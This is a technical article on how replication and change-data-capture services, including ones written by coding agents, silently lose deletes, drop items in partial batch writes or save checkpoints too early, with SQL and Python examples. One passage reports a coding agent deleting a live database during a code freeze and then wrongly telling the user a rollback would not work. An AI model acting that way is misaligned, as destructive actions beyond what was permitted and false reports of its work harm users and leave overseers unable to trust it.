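# Detecting silent data corruption in infrastructure code written by AI agents

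## What replication software does and what makes its errors silent

Replication software copies data from the database where an application first writes it (the source) to other systems (the copies), and updates the copies as the source changes. Silent data corruption here means stored data that is wrong or missing because of a software error that raised no alarm. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input, now write replication software too. Their code can pass its tests and report success while the copies diverge from the source.

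Organisations keep copies of their data because one database rarely suits every use. *Extending DBLog-Based Incremental Snapshots to Handle Orphan Rows in CDC Pipelines* (Andreakis, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a relational database holds the authoritative data, a search index handles text queries, and a data warehouse, built for large analytical queries, serves the analysts. Copies also let a firm analyse its production data without adding load to the production database (Murthy, *Change Data Capture*).

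For example, a shop might keep an orders table of 10 million rows in PostgreSQL, an open-source relational database. A coding agent has written a service that copies the table to a data warehouse in batches of 500 changes. The shop deletes 80 rows an hour from the original table as customers close accounts and staff clear out test orders.

### How the service copies the orders table

The service works through five steps, and repeats the last four for as long as it runs.

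1. Read the whole table once. This full read is the snapshot.
2. Read the change log, the ordered record of inserts, updates and deletes that the database keeps for recovery and replication.
3. Collect 500 changes into a batch.
4. Write the batch to the warehouse.
5. Save the checkpoint, the position in the change log from which the service resumes after a restart, and go back to step 2.

Copying data by reading the change log is called change data capture. The log alone cannot fill an empty warehouse, because PostgreSQL normally purges old log segments after some time, according to Red Hat's *Debezium connector for PostgreSQL*, the manual for a widely used log-reading tool. An order from three years ago may still be in the table but no longer in the log. Reading the table alone does not work either. A full read every hour would burden the source, and Murthy points out that a query for recently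 changed rows misses deletes, because the deleted rows are gone.

Joining the snapshot to the log is hard because the source keeps changing during the read. If the snapshot takes 45 minutes, the source deletes about 60 orders in that time, and the service has probably already copied some of them. *Generalized DBLog* (Andreakis, 2026) describes what can go wrong. A service that starts reading the log too late misses changes, and one that starts too early and handles the overlap in the wrong order can overwrite a newer row with an older one.

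PostgreSQL lets a client join a snapshot exactly to the stream of changes that follows it. The client creates a replication slot, a stream of changes that the server replays in their original order. According to PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding Concepts*, the server can export a snapshot along with the slot, and that snapshot shows exactly the state after which every change will appear in the stream. For the same purpose, Debezium's connector opens a transaction that sees one consistent version of the data, notes the current log position, reads every row, commits, and records that the snapshot is complete. It then streams changes from the position it noted. If it stops before recording completion, it starts over with a new snapshot.

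A service written by an agent that reads the table before creating the slot has none of this protection. It will still work correctly in any test where nothing writes to the table during the read.

### Delivering one row twice

Suppose order 7301 changes from "paid" to "shipped". The service writes the new status to the warehouse but crashes before saving the checkpoint, so on restart it resumes from the old position and sends the same change again. This is at-least-once delivery, in which every change reaches the copy and some reach it more than once.

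An idempotent write has the same effect whether the service applies it once or several times. Setting the status of order 7301 to "shipped" is idempotent, because applying it again changes nothing. Appending a row for order 7301 is not, because a second delivery adds a second row and a revenue report then counts the order twice.

Apache Kafka, a messaging system that many pipelines place between source and copy, guarantees at-least-once delivery by default, so the same change can arrive more than once. Its documentation relies on primary keys (the column that identifies each row) to make repeated updates harmless. If the software instead saves the checkpoint before writing the rows, no change arrives twice, but a crash between the two steps loses changes permanently. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* calls this at-most-once delivery. For copies outside Kafka, the Kafka documentation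 recommends storing the checkpoint in the same place as the data, so that either both change or neither does.

PostgreSQL can also repeat changes. A slot normally emits each change once, but after a server crash it may return to an earlier position and send recent changes again, and the client must handle the repeats. A service that appends rows where it should overwrite them therefore produces a correct table in normal operation and duplicates rows only after a crash, a case its author may never have tested.

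### Why no alarm sounds

Suppose the agent's code handles inserts and updates but skips deletes. Each skipped delete becomes a lost delete, one that happens at the source but never takes effect in the copy. The process keeps running, and every batch ends with a log line that accurately reports success, because the service wrote every row it tried to write. The checkpoint advances, and the lag monitor shows the copy a few seconds behind the source. PostgreSQL cannot detect the error because the replication slot holds no information about the state of the warehouse.

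Row counts can look right for weeks while errors build up. The warehouse gains 80 leftover rows an hour, or 13,440 a week, which is 0.13% of the table. Any comparison of counts has to tolerate some difference because the copy always runs slightly behind. With a tolerance of 1%, the alarm goes off after 100,000 leftover rows, which takes 52 days. Andreakis calls row counts "a coarse alarm", and they can miss errors entirely. If a partial batch left out 300 new orders while the warehouse held 300 leftover ones, the totals would match and 600 orders would be wrong. A wrong value in an existing row never changes the count.

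People are also unlikely to notice the bad rows by chance. The shop's website reads the source, so customers see correct orders. Analysts read the warehouse, but they look at sums and averages, and nobody has a reason to look up an order that a colleague deleted three weeks ago.

Failures of this kind are common in mature software written by people. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (2022) examined 109 real cases from nine widely used distributed systems in which the software did not behave as promised but showed no visible anomalies. Most violated guarantees that had been in place since the system's first stable release, so the systems' age had not eliminated these errors.

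PostgreSQL's replication had such an error. *Fix data loss in logical replication* (Kapila, 2025) describes how the database could lose changes when an administrator added a table to the replicated set while other transactions were writing to it. Those transactions used stale cached information to decode their changes. An update that PostgreSQL announced in May 2025 fixed this error and another that could apply the same data twice. Agent-written code therefore needs to meet a stricter standard than matching the usual tools, which have lost data too.

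Software can raise an alarm about wrong data only if someone has first defined what correct data is. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures in Production Distributed Systems* (2025) addresses the difficulty of writing such checks by hand, which takes deep knowledge of the system. It presents a tool that turns a system's existing tests into checks that run in production. These checks caught 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced. If the same agent wrote a service's code and tests, the checks can only be as good as the agent's tests.

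### How the damage spreads and outlives the evidence

Other systems read the warehouse, so its errors spread to them. A revenue report counts cancelled orders, a stock forecast uses the inflated figure, and a mailing list built from the orders table includes people who asked the shop to remove their data. Correcting the warehouse row later does not correct last month's report or recall the emails.

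An error of this kind delayed contact tracing in England in autumn 2020, with no AI involved. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran an automated process that moved positive Covid results into its central systems. Baroness Harding, who led the NHS Test and Trace service, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee, published by UK Parliament, that the process did not upload some Excel files that had grown past a size limit. The cases were missing from the public figures and reached contact tracers days late. Patients still got their own results on time, so nobody who could see an individual record had reason to complain. The agency found the gap on 2 October, after about a week.

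Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, counted 15,861 affected records and found that contact tracing for these cases finished three days later on average. An earlier modelling exercise had suggested 30 to 40% more deaths, but they found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. They did find some evidence of extra transmission outside households, and they could not count infections among untraced people. The harm was probably smaller than people first feared, but establishing this took three years and a linked national dataset.

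Public Health England could pass the missing cases on within hours because it still had the original results. The shop may no longer have the original changes. Kafka records a delete as a tombstone, a marker that the row is gone, and tombstones become eligible for removal after 24 hours by default. PostgreSQL also purges its log. If the shop keeps 14 days of warehouse backups and the error is three weeks old, every backup contains it. Taking a new snapshot does not fix missed deletes either, because a snapshot contains only rows that still exist. In an example from Andreakis, a replication tool stays down too long and misses the deletion of orders 4 and 7, and both orders remain in the search index after a complete new copy.

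As long as the source is intact, the shop can still compare the two tables and repair the copy's current state, a process called reconciliation. But it cannot recover the list of changes the copy missed or when it missed them, so it cannot easily tell which past reports were wrong. If the shop also deletes old orders from the source and relies on the warehouse as its archive, any deleted order that never reached the warehouse is lost.

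### Faulty processors and deleted databases

Hardware engineers use "silent data corruption" for a different problem, in which a processor or other component produces an incorrect result "without raising logs, exceptions, or error reports" (*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption*, 2026). The cause may be a manufacturing defect, a design bug or a passing disturbance. Meta (2025) put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. Defective servers are hard to find. Researchers ran a new method on more than 3,000 servers and found 39% more defective ones than the test programs' own checks did, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026).

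A defective processor and a software error can produce identical symptoms. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traced missing rows in a database to a defective processor, and an engineer looking only at the table could not have told that case from a software error. The remedies have little in common, though. Replacing a defective processor solves the problem because only one machine is affected. The orders service drops deletes on every machine it runs on, and hardware tests won't detect the error because the processors execute the faulty code correctly. Comparing source and copy is one of the few measures that catch both.

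The best-known accidents with coding agents and databases are also a different problem, because people notice them quickly. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune reported that it wiped out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, soon learned of the loss. The agent wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

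Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported a similar accident in which an automated clean-up deleted a course website's production database. The engineer, Alexey Grigorev, restored it with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. A deleted database stops the application that depends on it, so the owner knows roughly what went missing and when, and can choose an earlier backup. Masad's safeguards would not protect the orders service, which has every permission it needs, touches only the tables it should, and never does anything a reasonable approval rule would block.

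### Where a reviewer starts

Nothing in the running system points to the fault, so a reviewer of the orders service has to search for it, and the order of the steps matters. The reviewer first learns what can go wrong: how deletes get lost, how batches arrive in part, and which mistakes agents' code tends to contain. The reviewer can then state what the copy must guarantee, for example that once the service has applied the log up to some position, the warehouse holds exactly the orders that the source held at that position. A test needs a statement that precise to check against, and it has to include crashes and repeated deliveries, since the faults don't show up in normal operation. If an agent also wrote the tests, the reviewer checks them too, say by removing the code that handles deletes and seeing whether any test fails. The last step is to compare source and copy regularly in production,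 because a service handling 80 deletes an hour will eventually hit a failure that nobody thought to test.

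## How deletes get lost

A later read of the source table can repair a missed insert or update, but not a missed delete, because the deleted row is no longer there. Services lose deletes in several ways, and each leaves a different pattern of leftover rows that can point a reviewer to the cause.

### Polling for changed rows

The simplest way to keep a copy up to date doesn't use the change log. Every few minutes, the service queries for orders whose `updated_at` time is later than the latest `updated_at` in the warehouse, and writes the results there. This requires only permission to read the table, but the query misses every delete.

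In *CDC with Sling*, a guide to a data-copying tool, Slinger demonstrates the problem on a MySQL table of 50,000 orders. After a first full copy, Slinger added 2,000 orders, changed three and deleted five. The next run fetched 2,003 rows and ended with "execution succeeded", but the source then held 51,995 orders and the copy 52,000.

The SQL in Slinger's example contains a DELETE statement, but it only removes the old version of each row in the incoming batch before the tool inserts the new version. A deleted order never appears in a batch, so the statement never touches it. A reviewer who searches such code for the word DELETE may find a match and stop checking.

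With polling, rows deleted from the source since the first copy remain in the warehouse, so the warehouse's surplus grows at the source's delete rate, here 80 rows an hour. Polling works if the application marks orders as cancelled instead of deleting them, because the mark is an ordinary update. Otherwise the service has to read the change log. When Slinger switched to reading the log, one run applied two inserts, one update and three deletes, after which both tables held 51,994 orders.

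### Losing the place in the change log

A service can read the log only while the log still exists. MySQL keeps its log for 30 days by default, according to morling.dev, the blog of Gunnar Morling, a former leader of the Debezium project. A service that is off for longer than that permanently misses changes. PostgreSQL keeps each log segment until every replication slot's reader has acknowledged it, so a stopped reader can fill the server's disk. Since version 13, administrators have been able to cap this space with `max_slot_wal_keep_size`, which is unlimited by default. If they set a cap, PostgreSQL discards log that exceeds it, including log that a slow reader still needs.

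Morling writes that Debezium should never miss a change by itself, and that its developers treat any such loss as a highest-priority bug. Debezium can still miss changes if the database discards part of its log before Debezium reads it.

The slot itself can also disappear during a failover, when a second PostgreSQL server (the standby) takes over because the main server (the primary) has failed. Many firms run a standby that has all the data, but a slot normally exists only on the server where someone created it.

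*Surviving a Patroni failover with logical replication* (dbi services, 2026) appears to be the fullest public account of the result. It describes a laboratory reproduction with two servers under Patroni, which automates failovers, and Debezium copying changes to Kafka while a script inserted numbered rows. After the switch, Debezium found no slot, created a new one at the current log position, and continued to report its state as "RUNNING". Of the table's 255 rows, 250 reached Kafka. Rows 100 to 104 were lost because they were inserted between the switch and the creation of the new slot. The only clue was a log line showing that Debezium had created a slot. Depending on its configuration, Debezium can also fail with a visible error at this point.

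Using a load balancer to direct the service to the new primary doesn't solve the problem, because the slot is a file on the old primary's disk. Creating a slot with the same name on both servers is worse, as dbi services explains, because nothing advances the second slot while the service reads from the first. After a failover, the service finds a slot with the right name and resumes from the wrong place without raising an error. Fivetran, which sells ready-made copying services, describes a related case in *Data Integrity Issues After Recreating a Replication Slot With the Same Name*. It tells customers who drop and recreate a slot to copy their data again, because the new slot cannot reach changes made before it was created.

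### Forty orders that stay for good

According to morling.dev, the usual procedure after a failover in older PostgreSQL versions was to create a new slot and take a new snapshot. This would have restored all five missing rows in the laboratory test, where the script only inserted rows, but it does not repair lost deletes.

Suppose the shop's primary fails at 14:00, when source and warehouse both hold exactly 10,000,000 orders. The standby takes over within seconds and the website keeps working, but the slot is gone. At 14:30 the service creates a new slot and takes a snapshot that matches it. By then customers have placed 600 orders, staff have changed the status of 900, and the source has deleted 40, at its usual rate of 80 an hour.

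The snapshot contains 10,000,560 orders. The service writes them in 20,002 batches, inserting each order or updating it if the warehouse already has it. This adds the 600 new orders and corrects the 900 changed ones. No batch contains the 40 deleted orders, so their rows stay in the warehouse, which ends up with 10,000,600 rows. From 14:30 on, the new slot delivers every delete correctly, including those made during the snapshot. The 40 rows still remain because each order's only delete event was in a part of the log that the new slot cannot read.

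They make up 0.0004% of the table. A row-count alarm set at 1% would go off after about 2,500 such failovers.

If the service first loads the snapshot into a separate table, here `snapshot_orders`, two lines of SQL remove them:

```sql
DELETE FROM warehouse.orders AS w
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM snapshot_orders AS s WHERE s.order_id = w.order_id);
```

The statement deletes every warehouse order that is missing from the snapshot, so it must run before the service starts applying new changes. If it runs later, it also deletes newer orders, such as one a customer placed at 14:40, after the snapshot was taken. If the snapshot load stopped after 6 million rows, the statement deletes 4 million valid orders. To prevent this, the service should count the rows in `snapshot_orders`, compare the total with a count taken in the same source transaction as the snapshot, and stop if they differ. A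 shop that keeps old orders only in the warehouse must exclude them from the delete.

Even with a ready-made connector, the code that writes to the warehouse still has to do this. Red Hat recommends a Debezium mode that takes a snapshot at every start, so that the connector does not miss changes made around a failover. But a Debezium snapshot emits one read event for each existing row, so a deleted order produces no event. If the agent's code only applies the events it receives, the mode recovers missed inserts and updates but leaves the 40 rows in place.

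Rows left over from a lost slot can be recognised by their deletion times, if the application logs them. These times all fall within one short window that matches a failover or a long stop.

### Keeping the slot through a failover

PostgreSQL 17 introduced failover slots, which the standby keeps synchronized with the primary. dbi services repeated its experiment with a failover slot and found all 616 rows in Kafka, along with 74 duplicates that idempotent writes would handle.

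The feature needs several settings. Whoever creates the slot must mark it for failover, an option that is off by default in Debezium, according to StreamNative, which hosts Debezium connectors. The standby must run the process that synchronises slots. The primary must also hold back each change from the service until the standby has received it. Otherwise, the service could copy an order to the warehouse that the new primary never had, creating another kind of row that exists only in the warehouse.

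Slot synchronisation fails without any visible error if the standby's connection settings do not name a database. Ordinary standby connections do not need one, so the setting is easy to omit. The slot then never appears on the standby, and the operator finds out at the next failover. PostgreSQL 19 makes skipped synchronisation attempts easier to see, according to Fujitsu, whose engineers contributed to the work.

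The engineers in ShiftMag's *How to Survive Database Failover* were running PostgreSQL 16 and had to solve the problem themselves. Before losing any events, they noticed that a failover could open a gap. They treated the slot and Debezium's saved checkpoint as a pair, because after a failover the new primary must still hold every log entry that Debezium might request from its checkpoint. Patroni could copy slots to the standbys, but on a busy cluster this meant restarting the standbys, and by the time one returned, the primary had discarded information that the copied slot needed. The engineers instead created a slot on each standby by hand, at a position they had checked, and then let Patroni keep it up to date. Later production failovers showed no gaps.

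A service can also detect a replaced slot when it starts, by comparing the slot's position with its own checkpoint. *Contributing to Debezium* (Gallagher, 2025) describes a setting that engineers at the online retailer Zalando added to Debezium to control what happens when the two disagree. By default, Debezium does not compare them. With `trust_offset`, it stops with an error if the checkpoint is behind the slot, as it would be after a failover that replaced the slot. With `trust_slot` or `trust_greater_lsn`, it instead moves the checkpoint forward to the slot's position and continues, skipping any changes in between.

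Zalando can trust the slot because it has preserved its slots through failovers since 2018. For the orders service, trusting the slot would turn a detectable gap into a silent one. The strict option can raise an error when nothing is missing, because some database drivers advance the slot past log entries that contain no relevant changes. Red Hat still classed the setting as a preview in its Debezium 3.4.3 release and advised against using preview features in production. A reviewer should therefore check that the agent's code explicitly compares the two positions at startup, and read closely what it does when they differ.

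### Delete events that match no row

A delete event can also arrive on time and have no effect. In PostgreSQL, a table setting called replica identity determines which old values the log records when a row is updated or deleted. By default, the log records only the primary key. A delete event for order 7301 therefore contains only the order number.

Suppose the agent's code finds warehouse rows by order number and order date, because the warehouse partitions the table by date. Inserts work because their events contain the full row. In a delete event the date is NULL, and no SQL comparison with NULL is true, so the delete statement succeeds without removing any rows.

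The service's log would show 80 delete events an hour and no errors, while the warehouse removed nothing. Checking how many rows each statement affected can reveal the problem. An occasional zero is normal, because a repeated delete affects no rows if the first one succeeded, but a long run of zeros indicates a fault.

Setting the replica identity to FULL, which records every column, fixes this. StreamNative tells Debezium users to do the same if they match rows on columns outside the primary key, because otherwise the connector fails to produce proper tombstones. One contributor to Debezium's PostgreSQL issue list worried that the connector depends on a setting it doesn't control, and proposed that the connector set it at startup because a wrong value "can lead to data loss".

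Debezium emits no update or delete events for tables that have no primary key and use the default replica identity. PostgreSQL's built-in publications reject deletes on such a table with an error, but a pipeline that uses a different decoding plug-in may give no warning.

Yugabyte's *Logical replication CDC may fail to stream UPDATE or DELETE changes* describes a fault in YugabyteDB, a distributed database compatible with PostgreSQL, in which old row values were missing only for readers that had fallen behind. In some configurations, the database needs the previous version of a row before it can stream an update or delete. It keeps old versions for 15 minutes by default and is supposed to keep them longer while a reader is behind. The code that decided when to discard them checked for only two of the settings that needed the longer period. Under the other settings, the database discarded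 old versions too early, so readers more than 15 minutes behind received no event for the affected updates and deletes, while other readers received every change.

If the shop had used an affected version, a half-hour stop would have left about 20 deletes beyond the limit when the service restarted. Yugabyte fixed the error in versions 2.20.9, 2024.1.4 and 2024.2.1. It told affected users to drop the existing stream, create a new one and read a full snapshot before resuming. The snapshot restores the missed updates, but applying the missed deletes also requires the two lines of SQL above.

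### Deletions that produce no delete event

Some ways of removing rows from a database don't produce a delete event for each row. TRUNCATE empties a whole table at once, and PostgreSQL logs it as a single event of its own type. Debezium has skipped these events by default since version 2.0 (*Change skipped.operations behavior to default to truncate*). If staff truncate the orders table and reload it with corrected data, every order missing from the reload remains downstream as a leftover row.

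Dropping a partition has a similar effect. Large tables are often split by month so that the owner can discard an old month instantly. If the shop did this with three years of orders, dropping the oldest month would remove about 280,000 rows. This changes the table's structure, and Red Hat notes that PostgreSQL's log decoding does not report structural changes. The service therefore receives nothing, and the warehouse keeps the entire month, which shows up as a block of leftover rows with neighbouring dates. The shop can fix the process by dropping the same month from the warehouse too.

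Cascading deletes were the largest gap of this kind in MySQL. A shop can declare that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. InnoDB, MySQL's usual storage engine, used to carry out these cascaded deletes internally, below the layer that writes the log. Oracle, which owns MySQL, acknowledges that the cascaded changes never appeared in the row-based log and that downstream copies could miss them. If the shop deleted a customer with 12 orders, the log recorded the customer's deletion but not the deletion of the orders.

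Ordinary MySQL replicas still stayed correct because each one applied the customer's deletion and repeated the cascade itself, as MySQL's *Replication and Foreign Keys* explains. A warehouse usually has no cascade rule. An engineer could therefore check the replica, find it correct, and wrongly conclude that the log was complete.

MySQL 9.6 moved cascades into the layer that writes the log, so the log now contains an event for each deleted order. Readyset, a database caching company, dates the release to 20 January 2026. Administrators can restore the old behaviour at startup with `innodb_native_foreign_keys`, but the log will then omit those events again. PostgreSQL records cascaded deletes row by row, so the orders service would receive them, but an agent that reuses the code for a MySQL source might lose them. The sign of this loss is that every leftover order belongs to a customer who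 no longer exists.

### Tombstones that expire

Kafka can shrink a topic by keeping only the latest message for each order. For a deleted order, that message is a tombstone, which can expire after 24 hours. A warehouse writer that stops on Friday evening and resumes on Monday may therefore miss some of the weekend's deletes and never remove those orders from the warehouse.

Tombstone expiry can also let a late write restore a deleted order. If a slow retry delivers an old update after the delete, the tombstone in the copy blocks it, but only until the copy discards the tombstone. A row restored this way has a last write in the warehouse that is later than its deletion at the source. The other mechanisms leave rows with no writes since the deletion, unless a new snapshot has rewritten the table.

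### What users have reported from production

Most public reports stop before anyone establishes a cause. The most careful one is from a Fivetran customer, Fabian, in *Connector Improvement*. Fabian's firm copied invoices from an Oracle database to Databricks, a data platform, by reading archived logs. Row counts differed slightly in most tables. Invoice item 10316280 was marked as live in the copy but was missing from both the source and a separate snapshot. Fabian checked about 50 such items and found that all of them had been deleted from the source.

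Fabian then ruled out TRUNCATE and partition maintenance, because nobody had changed the table's structure since November 2023, two years before the affected rows. The table also had no cascading deletes or triggers. Fabian's remaining suspicion was that a log segment had been missing or unavailable when the connector needed it, so that the connector captured the inserts and missed the deletes. This is still a hypothesis, but it explains the small size of the differences better than a missing key does, since a missing key would have blocked every delete. Fivetran's only public reply was that it had moved the matter to a private support ticket. The 50 checks show that the leftover rows were real, but they don't measure what share of all deletes the connector lost.

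Debezium's *Oracle Connector Data Loss Issue* is weaker evidence of lost deletes. A user copying an Oracle table to PostgreSQL reported a constant difference in counts between the two and suspected missed updates and deletes. However, the reported configuration used `schema_only` mode, which copies the table's structure but none of its existing rows. That alone could produce a constant difference without any lost events. The tracker lists the issue as resolved.

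Numbered test rows give stronger evidence because a gap in the numbers shows exactly which event was lost. One Debezium user inserted a row with an increasing number at regular intervals, and after a connector restart number 808024 was missing from the output. A team can use the same method with little effort, but to cover deletes it would also have to delete some of the numbered rows and check that they disappear from the warehouse.

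### Why ordinary tests pass

A typical test starts a database, copies a few rows, then inserts, updates and deletes some while the service is running, and compares the tables. The slot exists throughout, so the delete arrives and the test passes. The error appears only if a delete happens while the service is stopped and the log or slot is then lost. A test that recreates this failure but only inserts rows during the stop, as the dbi services script did, still misses the error because the next snapshot restores all those rows and the tables match.

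Tests miss other mechanisms because they are short and simple. A test that finishes in 20 seconds never reaches YugabyteDB's 15-minute limit or Kafka's 24-hour limit. A test on a single server has no failover. If the test's author writes the delete events by hand, the events will probably include every column, although real ones carry only the key. A test that deletes orders directly does not check whether deleting a customer also removes that customer's orders.

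A test for the lost slot needs only three orders. It starts with A and B in both tables, then stops the service, drops the slot, deletes A, inserts C, and restarts the service. A correct service either ends with B and C in the copy or stops and reports the gap. A service that takes a new snapshot and only inserts or updates leaves A, B and C in the copy. The test must compare the order numbers, not just the row count.

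## How batches get partly written and checkpoints run ahead

Most of the lost deletes described so far happen because a change never reaches the service. A service can also receive every change and lose some while writing them to the copy. If the copy accepts only part of a batch, the service may treat the whole batch as done, leaving a partial batch. The service may also save a checkpoint for changes that the copy does not hold yet. In both cases it never requests the missing changes again, and it loses inserts and updates as well as deletes.

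### Requests that succeed while items fail

Sending 500 changes in 500 requests is slow, so most data systems offer a bulk interface that takes many changes in one request. The request can succeed even if the system rejects some of the changes, and the caller can tell only by reading the response body.

DynamoDB, Amazon's hosted key-value database, accepts up to 25 puts and deletes per `BatchWriteItem` call. According to AWS's *batch-write-item*, each put or delete happens completely or not at all, but a call can complete only some of them. If a throughput limit or an internal fault stops some items, the response returns them in `UnprocessedItems`, and the caller must resend them. The call raises a throttling error only when throttling stops every item, so a call that writes one item and leaves 24 unwritten still returns as a success.

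Kinesis, Amazon's service for streams of records, behaves similarly. AWS's *PutRecords* shows a sample response with HTTP status 200 (success) in which two of three records failed, one because it exceeded the rate limit of its shard (a section of the stream) and the other because of an internal failure. Elastic's *Bulk index or delete documents* also shows a bulk request to the search engine Elasticsearch that returns 200 although two of its three operations failed.

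| Interface | Limit per call | Field that code must read | Where the failed items are |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB `BatchWriteItem` | 25 items | `UnprocessedItems` | In that field, ready to resend |
| Kinesis `PutRecords` | 500 records | `FailedRecordCount` | Entries of `Records` that have an `ErrorCode` |
| Elasticsearch `_bulk` | 100 MB by default | `errors` | Entries of `items` that have an `error` |

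Elasticsearch also gives each item its own status number, but the number alone doesn't show whether the item failed. In one of Elastic's samples, a delete of a document that doesn't exist has status 404 while the overall `errors` field is false. Repeated deletes are normal after a restart, so code that treats every 404 as a failure will retry harmless deletes forever. An update to a missing document also has status 404, but it comes with an `error` entry and is a real failure. Code should therefore test for the `error` entry and ignore the status number.

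A library between the service and the database can hide these fields. The GitHub issue *batch write ignoring failed writes* reports that a DynamoDB library ignored failed writes in a batch. If the agent's code doesn't mention `UnprocessedItems`, a reviewer needs to look for it in the library's code.

### Twenty changes that nobody sends again

Suppose the shop's warehouse has a bulk interface that reports failures as Kinesis does, and the agent wrote this:

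```python
response = warehouse.write_batch(changes)        # 500 changes
if response.status == 200:
    save_checkpoint(changes[-1].position)
    log("500 changes written")
```

On a busy morning the service sends 500 changes. The warehouse accepts 480 and rejects 20 because the load exceeds its rate limit, but it still returns status 200. The service therefore saves the checkpoint and logs 500 changes as written. The 20 rejected changes are now behind the checkpoint, so the service will not read them again, even after a restart.

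Later events repair some of the damage. If a refused change was a new order that ships the same afternoon, the shipping event carries the whole row and the service inserts it then. Nobody notices that the order was missing from the warehouse for a few hours. But if the refused change was the last one for its order, no later event repairs it. An order that was delivered stays "shipped" in the warehouse permanently, and a row whose delete was refused is never removed. An investigator who looks a month later will therefore find errors almost only in finished orders, which is little help in finding the cause.

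Rate limits also make the losses cluster in the busiest hours, and a test that copies ten rows never reaches the limit. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, has a better chance of finding the mistake. AWS's *Check failed records when using kinesis* describes an automatic check for `putRecords` calls whose results the code does not inspect.

### Resending what the copy refused

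The corrected version keeps sending until the warehouse has accepted every change, and only then saves the checkpoint:

```python
pending = latest_change_per_order(changes)
delay = 0.1                                      # seconds
while pending:
    response = warehouse.write_batch(pending)
    pending = [change for change, result in zip(pending, response.results)
               if result.error]
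    if pending:
        sleep(delay)
        delay = min(delay * 2, 30)
save_checkpoint(changes[-1].position)
```

The loop matches results to changes by position, which works for Kinesis and Elasticsearch because both return results in the order of the request. It doubles the delay after each failure, as AWS strongly recommends, because an immediate retry can hit the same limit.

The first line keeps only the latest change to each order in a batch, so that a retry doesn't overwrite a newer change with an older one. Suppose a batch moves order 7301 to "paid" and then to "shipped". If the warehouse rejected the first change and accepted the second, retrying the first would write "paid" over "shipped". Keeping only the latest change is safe provided each event carries the whole row. DynamoDB rejects an entire call that contains two operations on the same item. Kinesis accepts both but does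 not guarantee their order.

The loop can run forever because some rejections are permanent. If a customer types a note that is longer than the warehouse column allows, the warehouse will reject that row every time. The checkpoint then stays where it is, and every later change waits behind that row. Over a 60-hour weekend, 4,800 deletes would queue up, and PostgreSQL's log would keep growing, as it does when a reader stops.

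The lag monitor will at least show this failure. Giving up after five attempts and moving on would bring back the silent loss that the loop was meant to prevent. A reply in the GitHub issue on the DynamoDB library supports retrying without limit, on the ground that throttling eventually lets every item through. That reasoning suits `UnprocessedItems`, which holds items stopped by throttling or an internal fault. If an item is too large, DynamoDB instead rejects the whole call. Elasticsearch returns temporary and permanent failures in the same list, so the code has to separate them. Example code from Elastic treats status 429 ("too many requests") as worth retrying and any other failure as very likely a mismatch between the data and the column type. *Error Logs*, a guide to the related search engine OpenSearch, also recommends logging the specific reason for each failed item.

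When a change is permanently rejected, the service can store the change and its error in a separate table, raise an alarm, and continue. It must store the change before it saves the checkpoint, or a crash between the two steps will lose the change. It also needs to stop when the number of stored changes reaches a limit, for example 20 an hour. Without a limit, a changed column type could send every new order to the separate table while the lag monitor shows a healthy service.

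A later repair should read each order's current row from the source and write it to the warehouse, or delete the warehouse row if the source no longer has one. Simply replaying the stored changes could bring back an order that the shop has since deleted, because the replay would include the order's insert.

Code that handles the reported errors can still lose data if it abandons the rest of its work. In *Lossing the rest documents when BulkIndexError occured*, a post on Elastic's forum, a user sent 1,000 documents through a Python helper, caught the exception and wrote the failed items to a file, but found the other documents missing from the index. This is probably because the helper splits its input into groups of 500 and by default raises the exception after the first group with a failure, so it never sends the next group.

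### Lost logs at Cloudflare

Waiting for the copy to accept a change is safe only while something upstream still holds that change. The orders service can wait because PostgreSQL keeps its log. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other firms, sends its customers records of that traffic in batches. It buffers the records in case a receiver is slow, and on 14 November 2024 that buffer failed.

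Cloudflare (2024) traces the failure to a bug in the system that generates configuration files. The system produced a blank file, which meant that no customer had asked for logs. But an old safeguard in the forwarding program treated the blank file as a missing configuration and forwarded every customer's logs. Each customer's logs need their own buffer, so the number of buffers rose about fortyfold and the buffering system became unresponsive. The buffering system had built-in protection against such a surge, but nobody had configured that protection.

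The team noticed the blank file quickly and reverted the change in under five minutes, but recovery took hours and required a full reset and restart. Over about 3.5 hours, Cloudflare permanently lost roughly 55% of the logs it normally sends. It sends about 4.5 trillion logs a day, so it lost around 360 billion if traffic was average. Cloudflare promised alerts for these misconfigurations and regular overload tests.

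This failure was obvious, but detecting it quickly did not recover the data. A reviewer of the orders service can check how long PostgreSQL will keep the log while the warehouse rejects writes. The reviewer can also check what the service does with an empty configuration, because a service that reads an empty list of tables may copy nothing and report success.

### When to save the checkpoint

A crash can lose changes if the service saves the checkpoint before writing the rows, or repeat them if it saves the checkpoint afterwards. The table shows how many changes are lost or repeated in a batch of 500 when the service crashes with none, some or all of the batch in the warehouse.

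| In the warehouse at the crash | Checkpoint saved before the write | Checkpoint saved after the write | Checkpoint and rows in one transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 500 changes lost | Service sends all 500, with no repeats | Service sends all 500, with no repeats |
| 300 of 500 | 200 changes lost | Service sends all 500, of which 300 are repeats | Warehouse undoes the 300, and the service sends all 500 |
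| 500 of 500 | Nothing lost | Service sends all 500 again if it had not yet saved the checkpoint | Nothing lost or repeated once the transaction commits |

A single inequality explains the whole table. Let *W* be the latest log position up to which the warehouse holds every change, and let *C* be the checkpoint. If *C* is greater than *W*, a restart skips the missing changes between them. If *C* is less than *W*, a restart repeats changes. Correct code therefore keeps

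*C* ≤ *W*

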